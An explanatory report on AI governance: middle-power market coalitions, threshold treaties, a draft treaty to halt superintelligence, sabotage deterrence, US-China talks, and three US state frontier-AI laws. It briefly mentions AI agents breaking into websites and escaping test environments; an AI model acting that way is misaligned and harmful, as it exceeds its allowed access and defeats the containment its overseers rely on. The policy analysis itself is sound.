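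PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October 2026 article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a version that doesn't need either AI superpower. They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. The governments would also share test facilities and a system for monitoring incidents, and would try to agree on a common agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

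Combining markets can change a developer's decision about whether to comply. In the invented example used for the Brussels effect, a developer chose to leave a market worth €30 million a year rather than build a compliant model. Four such markets with a single standard would be worth €120 million a year, and if the other figures stayed the same, the developer would profit most by selling the compliant version everywhere.

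The governments would have to stay united, though. According to Chatham House, many middle powers are less willing to adopt strict rules because they worry about losing access to frontier AI. A developer could exploit that worry by offering one member early access in return for an exemption. The threat to close the market would be most believable if members had alternatives, such as good open-weight models, but those come mainly from China and may have fewer safeguards than the products they would replace.

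### Treaties that wait for enough members

A government may accept strict rules only if it knows that its rivals will do the same. A treaty can provide that assurance with a participation threshold. No state is bound until enough states have joined, so signing early carries little risk.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, took this form. It could take effect only after it was joined by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered. Members then restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, says that this combination dealt with both free riding and the fear of acting alone. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, set limits for only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could leave the work to them, and the 38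 had no assurance that their own cuts would be enough.

Anomaly doubts that treaty design explains the whole difference. Substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals were fairly cheap and worked well, while cleaner energy was expensive. AI safety includes both kinds of problem. Containing a test properly costs a developer little, so a treaty like the Montreal Protocol might work for that. If the standard forbids building a more capable model, developers have no cheap substitute.

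A threshold for frontier AI should also be based on shares of computing power, much as Montreal's used shares of consumption, rather than on the number of countries. A hundred countries could join without including either of the two where most development takes place. Epoch AI's figures give the United States 72% of computing power and China 10%. On those figures, a 75% threshold would give only the United States a veto, and a 95% threshold would give China one too.

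A veto over whether a treaty takes effect protects states that join from acting alone, but it lets one state block everyone. For example, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not.

### When one capable state stays out

Whether a treaty should go ahead without a capable state depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose five states can build dangerous AI and each makes 2 units of safety effort. A treaty raises each member's effort to 6 units. The last row of the table shows the same treaty in terms of risk, assuming it cuts each member's independent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 5% to 1%. All these figures are invented.

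| Measure | No treaty | Four of the five join | All five join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection under weakest-link | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Protection under total-effort | 10 | 26 | 30 |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 22.6% | 8.7% | 4.9% |

The four members' effort achieves nothing under the weakest-link rule, but it achieves 80% of what a complete treaty would under the total-effort rule. The bottom row, which combines the risks with the product formula, shows nearly the same pattern as total-effort because the outsider is no more dangerous than the members were before they joined.

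The incomplete treaty would reduce risk less if the outsider were more dangerous or took over work that the members had given up. If the outsider's risk were 30% instead of 5%, the treaty would lower the total only from 43% to 33%. The commentary in Resources describes the second problem for climate agreements, where industries that emit a lot of carbon can shift production to countries without limits. If the outsider doubled its number of training runs, the chance of a catastrophe with four members would rise from 8.7% to 13.3%, still much lower than with no treaty.

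The first row applies if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, any superintelligence would kill everyone. A treaty that left out one state able to build it would then mostly delay that outcome. Under either view, states without that ability matter much less as long as they don't acquire it, so keeping chips from reaching more states also reduces the number of governments that have to agree.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

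In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable AI until somebody could show how to continue safely. People could keep using existing models.

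The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, far fewer than developers already use for frontier models. Members would track AI chips, and any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to operate under monitoring. Because better methods could let a developer build a dangerous system with less computing power, the treaty would also prohibit research that led towards superintelligence or made violations harder to detect.

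The treaty's design follows from the weakest-link rule. It covers the two states with the most capacity and doesn't require them to trust each other. But monitoring research is far harder than counting chips, because a few people with good ideas can work without a large building or much electricity. The treaty would also forgo the benefits of more capable AI for an unknown number of years, which is a very large sacrifice to anyone who thinks the danger is small or distant.

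Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. Chatham House says that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. The draft treaty may avoid part of China's objection, because tracking chips would reveal less than inspecting weights, but inspectors would still have to establish what the chips were doing.

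### Threats against a dangerous project

If a state refuses every offer, others may threaten its project directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major powers are already moving towards such a standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the attempt, first through covert interference or cyberattacks and then, if those failed, perhaps by striking the rival's data centres. Knowing this, neither side would make the attempt.

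The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but the timing is different. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, whereas here a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how far the rival's project has got. Computing power gives some indication, but a breakthrough in methods might be invisible from outside, and gradual progress offers no obvious point at which to attack.

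The threat must also be believable. Suppose, for illustration, that the conflict following sabotage would be a tenth as bad as the catastrophe the sabotage was meant to prevent. Sabotage that was certain to stop the project would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe was above 10%, or above 20% if the sabotage had only an even chance of working. A government that privately put the chance of catastrophe at 5% would be bluffing if it threatened sabotage, and its rival might guess this.

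Fear of a rival's victory gives governments another motive for sabotage, which makes the threat more believable but less useful for safety. A state that feared domination would sabotage a careful project close to success as readily as a reckless one. The threat might delay superintelligence, but it would give developers no reason to test their models better or contain their agents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack and being more open about their projects, but both steps require some of the cooperation that the threat was supposed to replace.

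### What the United States and China have agreed

In late September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the US and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.

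Governments can use the channel to share only the incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a system requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thinks one likely case is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The Medicare breach shows why mandatory reporting matters, because Australia learned of it only when OpenAI chose to send an email.

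On 10 November, Bessent described more ambitious plans, saying he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the results, but they would help each side judge what the other's models could do.

The new American chip rule appeared six days later, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

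Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must be involved before either country launches a major military operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. The understanding covers the use of AI in war, not the development of frontier models, so a laboratory in either country could comply with it and still build a system that nobody could control.

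Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change, because he had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The United States and China have so far promised to talk and to warn each other, but have not set a common standard for developers. Such promises can help if each side is willing to be careful as long as the other is, as the non-binding pledges did in Carlsson and colleagues' experiment. They help much less if either side would rather win. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, gives a reason to expect the second case. VOA reports that he thinks China is close enough behind the United States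 to believe it can catch up, and that the September agreement may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

Chatham House expects a lasting system of AI governance to emerge, if at all, only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperating. The failures of mid-2026 may have pushed the two governments a little toward cooperation, since they announced the incident channel within weeks of learning about them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

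## Can one jurisdiction test AI rules independently of the others?

One argument for letting each jurisdiction write its own AI rules is that the others can learn from the results. The best-known version comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down a 1925 Oklahoma law that required a licence for new ice plants and let the state refuse one if a town already had enough ice. Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country", in an opinion reproduced in *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*. Later decisions have effectively superseded the majority's ruling, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*.

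The ice trade suited Brandeis's argument. Ice melts in transit and is expensive to ship relative to its value, so each plant served a small area. If the licences raised prices, only Oklahomans paid more. The results were also easy to observe, because customers reportedly filed 375 formal complaints against Oklahoma's ice companies in 1924, and officials could count complaints again once the law had taken effect. Brandeis valued such trials because he thought nobody could yet predict which economic remedies would work, and nobody can yet predict which AI rules will work either.

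Brandeis said a state could experiment with policy "without risk to the rest of the country." Under the weakest-link argument, frontier AI does not meet that condition. If the least careful jurisdiction determines how safe everyone is, a state that tries light rules for frontier AI exposes the whole world to the risk. Whether a jurisdiction can experiment independently depends on whether the harm from a mistake stays within its borders, and on whether anyone can tell from the results which rule was better.

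### Where the harm from a mistake falls

Suppose a global AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and one jurisdiction would suffer 5% of the losses. Loosening its rules would earn its economy $1 billion a year and raise the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Tightening them would cost its economy $1 billion a year and lower the chance by the same amount. The table shows the yearly effects in billions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

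| Change | Home economy | Expected catastrophe losses at home | Expected catastrophe losses elsewhere | Balance at home | Balance for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rules | +1.0 | −0.5 | −9.5 | +0.5 | −9.0 |
| Stricter rules | −1.0 | +0.5 | +9.5 | −0.5 | +9.0 |

The looser rules impose expected losses of $9.5 billion a year on people who had no vote on them. The stricter rules benefit those same people at the expense of the jurisdiction that adopted them. A government that judged each experiment only by the government's own gains and losses would keep the looser rules and repeal the stricter ones.

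A lax experiment exports this risk only if the jurisdiction hosts dangerous work or attracts it.

### Can a strict experiment export harm?

Strict rules can also harm outsiders, either by driving developers to relocate or by delaying technology that protects people. Suppose a state requires three extra months of testing before a developer releases a model for finding software flaws. If defenders in other jurisdictions would have used the model to prevent five serious intrusions a month, the delay allows 15 intrusions. But the tests might also reveal a fault that would have let criminals carry out 200 intrusions. The delay then prevents more intrusions on average than it allows only if the chance of finding such a fault is above 7.5%. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any rule that delays a defensive tool.

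A jurisdiction that tests a strict rule also does not always bear the rule's full cost. When California makes a company spend more on testing, the customers and shareholders who pay for it may live anywhere. The jurisdiction comes closest to bearing the full cost when the rule covers use within its territory, as it would if a state forbade its hospitals to rely on a certain system.

These replies reduce the asymmetry but do not remove it. A state can end a harmful delay by repealing the rule, after which everyone gets the tool, but nobody can recall a published model or undo a catastrophe. Still, a delay can do permanent harm if the danger is already present. If a withheld model would have sped up work on a vaccine during a pandemic, repealing the rule later would not help those who had died. The case for letting states experiment with strict rules is therefore weaker when the rules hold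 back defences than when they cover, say, how to contain a test.

### Why comparing jurisdictions can mislead

Even a harmless experiment is of little use if nobody can interpret the result. The usual method is to compare a jurisdiction that has the rule with one that does not. This works only if the rule does not affect the second jurisdiction. Statisticians say there is interference when the treatment given to one unit in an experiment affects the outcome of another.

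In an invented example, two jurisdictions would each have 10 AI incidents a year without any rule. One adopts a rule that prevents 4 incidents at home. Developers find it convenient to apply the rule to three-quarters of their work in the other jurisdiction too, which prevents 3 more. The first jurisdiction now has 6 incidents and the second has 7. Comparing the two jurisdictions shows a difference of 1 incident, although the rule prevented 7. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of developers' work, also with invented numbers.

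| Share of work elsewhere that follows the rule | Incidents at home | Incidents elsewhere | Difference | Incidents prevented in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Half | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 6 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

As developers apply the rule more widely, it does more good, but a comparison between jurisdictions shows less of its effect. If every developer applied it worldwide, the comparison would show no effect, even though the rule was doing the most good.

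Relocation produces the opposite error. If the rule prevents no incidents but moves work that causes 2 incidents a year to the second jurisdiction, the first jurisdiction has 8 incidents and the second has 12. The difference is 4, the same as in the first row of the table, where the rule prevented 4 incidents.

Comparing one jurisdiction before and after the rule avoids this problem, but AI changes quickly, and those changes can hide the rule's effect. If wider use of agents would have doubled incidents from 10 to 20 in each jurisdiction, and the rule limits them to 16 where it applies, the rule appears to have failed even though it prevented four incidents.

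Medical researchers face interference when they test vaccines, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect an unvaccinated classmate. Comparing the two children therefore understates the vaccine's benefit. Researchers can instead compare whole villages that are far enough apart for few infections to pass between them. Finding such separate units is much harder for frontier AI, because the same few companies serve most of the world. A unit big enough to contain the spillovers would cover nearly the whole world, leaving no similar unit for comparison.

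### Catastrophes leave nothing to compare

A global catastrophe is the extreme case of interference because it strikes every jurisdiction, whatever its rules. If one country adopts a rule that halves the risk from its own developers, comparing its outcome with another country's won't show whether the rule worked, because a disaster that begins in either country would strike both, and without a disaster there is no difference to observe.

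The history of the whole world is hardly more informative. Suppose a rule might have cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A decade without a catastrophe is 90% likely if the rule worked and 82% likely if it did nothing. Someone who initially gave the rule a 50% chance of having worked should raise that to only about 53% after such a decade.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that institutions for nuclear safety and pandemics developed over decades by learning from practice, but that more severe failures and shorter response times may make this approach undesirable or infeasible for AI. Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies and governments instead file plans with a public authority, stating what they would do in specified emergencies. The authority could check whether the plans fit together and find gaps before a disaster,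 but it could not tell whether anyone would follow the plans under pressure.

### Three state laws and the same few developers

Three US states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI: first California (SB 53), then New York (the RAISE Act) and, in July 2026, Illinois (SB 315). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the laws' shared requirements, which include publishing a framework for managing risk and reporting serious incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315 before signature, counts a risk as catastrophic if, among other possibilities, a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

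The laws differ mainly in how they require developers to account for their conduct. The table is based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* and, for the Illinois reporting deadline, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
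| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State body in charge of reports or of the law | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

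Penalties and regulatory powers also differ. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, while New York allows $3 million for repeat violations. New York's regulator can write detailed rules under the RAISE Act, but in California the legislature has to update the definitions itself.

Nearly every leading developer faces all three laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that a state's law can apply to a developer based elsewhere if people in the state can use its models. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California and Illinois put heavier duties on developers with large revenues, and Illinois sets the revenue threshold at $500 million a year.

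Levi and colleagues call the result a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it a de facto national standard, because developers operate in these states and everywhere else. Both descriptions are fair, since the paperwork varies by state but a company will probably have one set of safety practices. Those shared practices make it hard to learn from the three experiments. If a laboratory tests its models more carefully because of SB 53, Texans are safer too, so Texas can't serve as the comparison state without the rule.

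### Which comparisons survive?

Counting incident reports would be a poor way to compare the states. A single incident may lead to a report in all three, and a higher count may only reflect better reporting. For example, a state that records 90% of its 20 incidents would count 18 and look less safe than a state that records 30% of its 40 incidents and counts 12.

However, the overlap between the laws allows a different and unusually clean comparison. When an incident falls under both laws, the developer should report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Officials could compare the two reports to see what the extra days added. This would show how soon a government could warn others about a danger and how much it would know. The comparison would not work if developers sent California the same report they sent New York. It also would not cover incidents that developers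 miss. New York's deadline depends on the developer reasonably believing that an incident has occurred, so a deadline of that kind would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach.

Audits offer more direct evidence about safety. According to DLA Piper (2026), SB 315 is the only US AI law that requires third-party audits. Cooley says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Readers will be able to compare developers with one another and follow each developer from year to year. But a compliance audit shows only whether a company kept its promises and followed the law. A company could pass every year with a framework that overlooked its models' most dangerous behaviour. Comparing Illinois with New York won't show whether audits help, since the audited company is the same in both places.

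Illinois could have learned more by auditing a randomly chosen half of the developers in 2028 and the rest in 2029. It could then have compared audited and unaudited companies in the first year, instead of comparing states. With perhaps ten companies, only a large effect would be detectable, and some interference would remain, because an unaudited company could read the published findings and correct the same faults. Illinois could also compare developers just above the revenue threshold with those just below it, but there may be too few of either to learn much.

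How well companies protect their models' weights from theft also affects catastrophic risk. A company's protection of a given set of weights is the same for California as for Ohio, so comparing states isn't useful here. States can instead compare companies, or check whether protection improves after a law takes effect. A good result would mean that ordinary thieves are less likely to succeed, but it would not show whether the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service or how dangerous the model is while its developer controls it.

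Even compliance cost, which seems the easiest effect to measure, is hard to attribute to one law, because work done for one law can reduce the cost of complying with another. Suppose a developer spends $5 million on a framework for California and then $500,000 to adapt it for New York. New York's law appears ten times cheaper, but if New York had acted first, its law would have appeared expensive and California's cheap. The combined cost is more reliable, but it doesn't show how much the precautions are worth.

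States can properly compare their rules for harms that are common and affect their own residents, such as fraud, deepfakes and risks to children from chatbots. If Utah required chatbot companies to protect children and Nevada didn't, researchers could compare the number of cases in each state, as long as companies didn't extend the Utah protections to Nevada. The results might show which state has competent regulators. Researchers would learn little about catastrophic risk from them, because a filter that keeps a chatbot from harming a teenager does nothing to stop an AI agent from escaping its test environment.

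Comparisons of how the regulators work also remain valid. New York's regulator can rewrite an outdated definition, while California has to wait for its legislature to do so. In a few years, it should be clear which state kept up better with the technology.

### The legal position in early December 2026

Many of these comparisons would end if Congress replaced the state laws with a national one. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law on the same subject, but as of early December 2026 no federal statute pre-empts the three frontier laws. California's is in force, and New York's and most of Illinois's are due to start on 1 January 2027.

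Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes other means the Trump administration has tried. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override a law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

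Congress could settle whether states may set their own AI rules, but it has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have restricted state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could have pre-empted all three frontier laws.

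Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. In return, developers would face similar duties nationally, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill between its referral to committee in July and early September.

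The Democrats then won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Trahan's office has published an outline but not the full text.

### Does the laboratory argument apply to frontier AI?

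Brandeis defended state experiments on the condition that they not put the rest of the country at risk. That condition supports a national rule where one state's mistake can harm the whole country. He also wrote that the nation, as well as the states, must have the power to experiment.

Some defenders of state laws accept part of this. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in Washington on 1 December where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy". He would let them keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This roughly separates the harms that states can compare from those they can't. But his own bill goes beyond what he would leave to the states. According to Broadband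 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would make large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents to Utah. The bill failed this year after the White House opposed it, and he intends to bring it back. His two positions are consistent if states are to act only until Congress does.

Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that conflicting state rules burden companies, especially small ones, and may drive some services out of a state. His examples came from online safety laws, and his objection is weaker against the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties apply to very large companies. His association estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)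 notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure the cost of three laws on catastrophic risk.

Opponents of pre-emption reply that a national rule might lock in a poor design. Fiefia said that three years is "a lifetime in AI", and in June he was one of 203 state legislators who signed a letter against the three-year freeze. States can also give Congress ideas. Illinois borrowed most of its law from California and added the audit, and Virginia has told officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work. Congress and other legislatures can copy a workable audit procedure without knowing whether it has prevented a catastrophe.

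The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that coordination between jurisdictions can reduce experimentation. That is a real loss for reporting deadlines, audit methods and local harms, where jurisdictions can learn from trying different rules. Less is lost in preventing global catastrophes, because separate experiments could never have shown which rule worked. Different rules may still provide insurance. If a developer's incident falls outside one state's definition, another state's may cover it, and a single federal definition would remove that second chance to catch it.

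Trahan's revised approach, known as floor pre-emption, tries to keep some of the variety by letting states be stricter than the federal law but not laxer. This would prevent the experiments most likely to endanger outsiders and permit those that mostly protect them. Alan Butler of EPIC told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts. Companies might gain little from a floor, however, since a stricter rule in one large state could still govern what they do nationwide.

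Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 72 hours, it would be tougher than the usual 15 days under California's SB 53 but more lenient than that law's 24-hour rule for emergencies. SB 53's reporting rules could then survive or fall depending on whether a court compared the two laws clause by clause or as a whole. None of the three panellists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.
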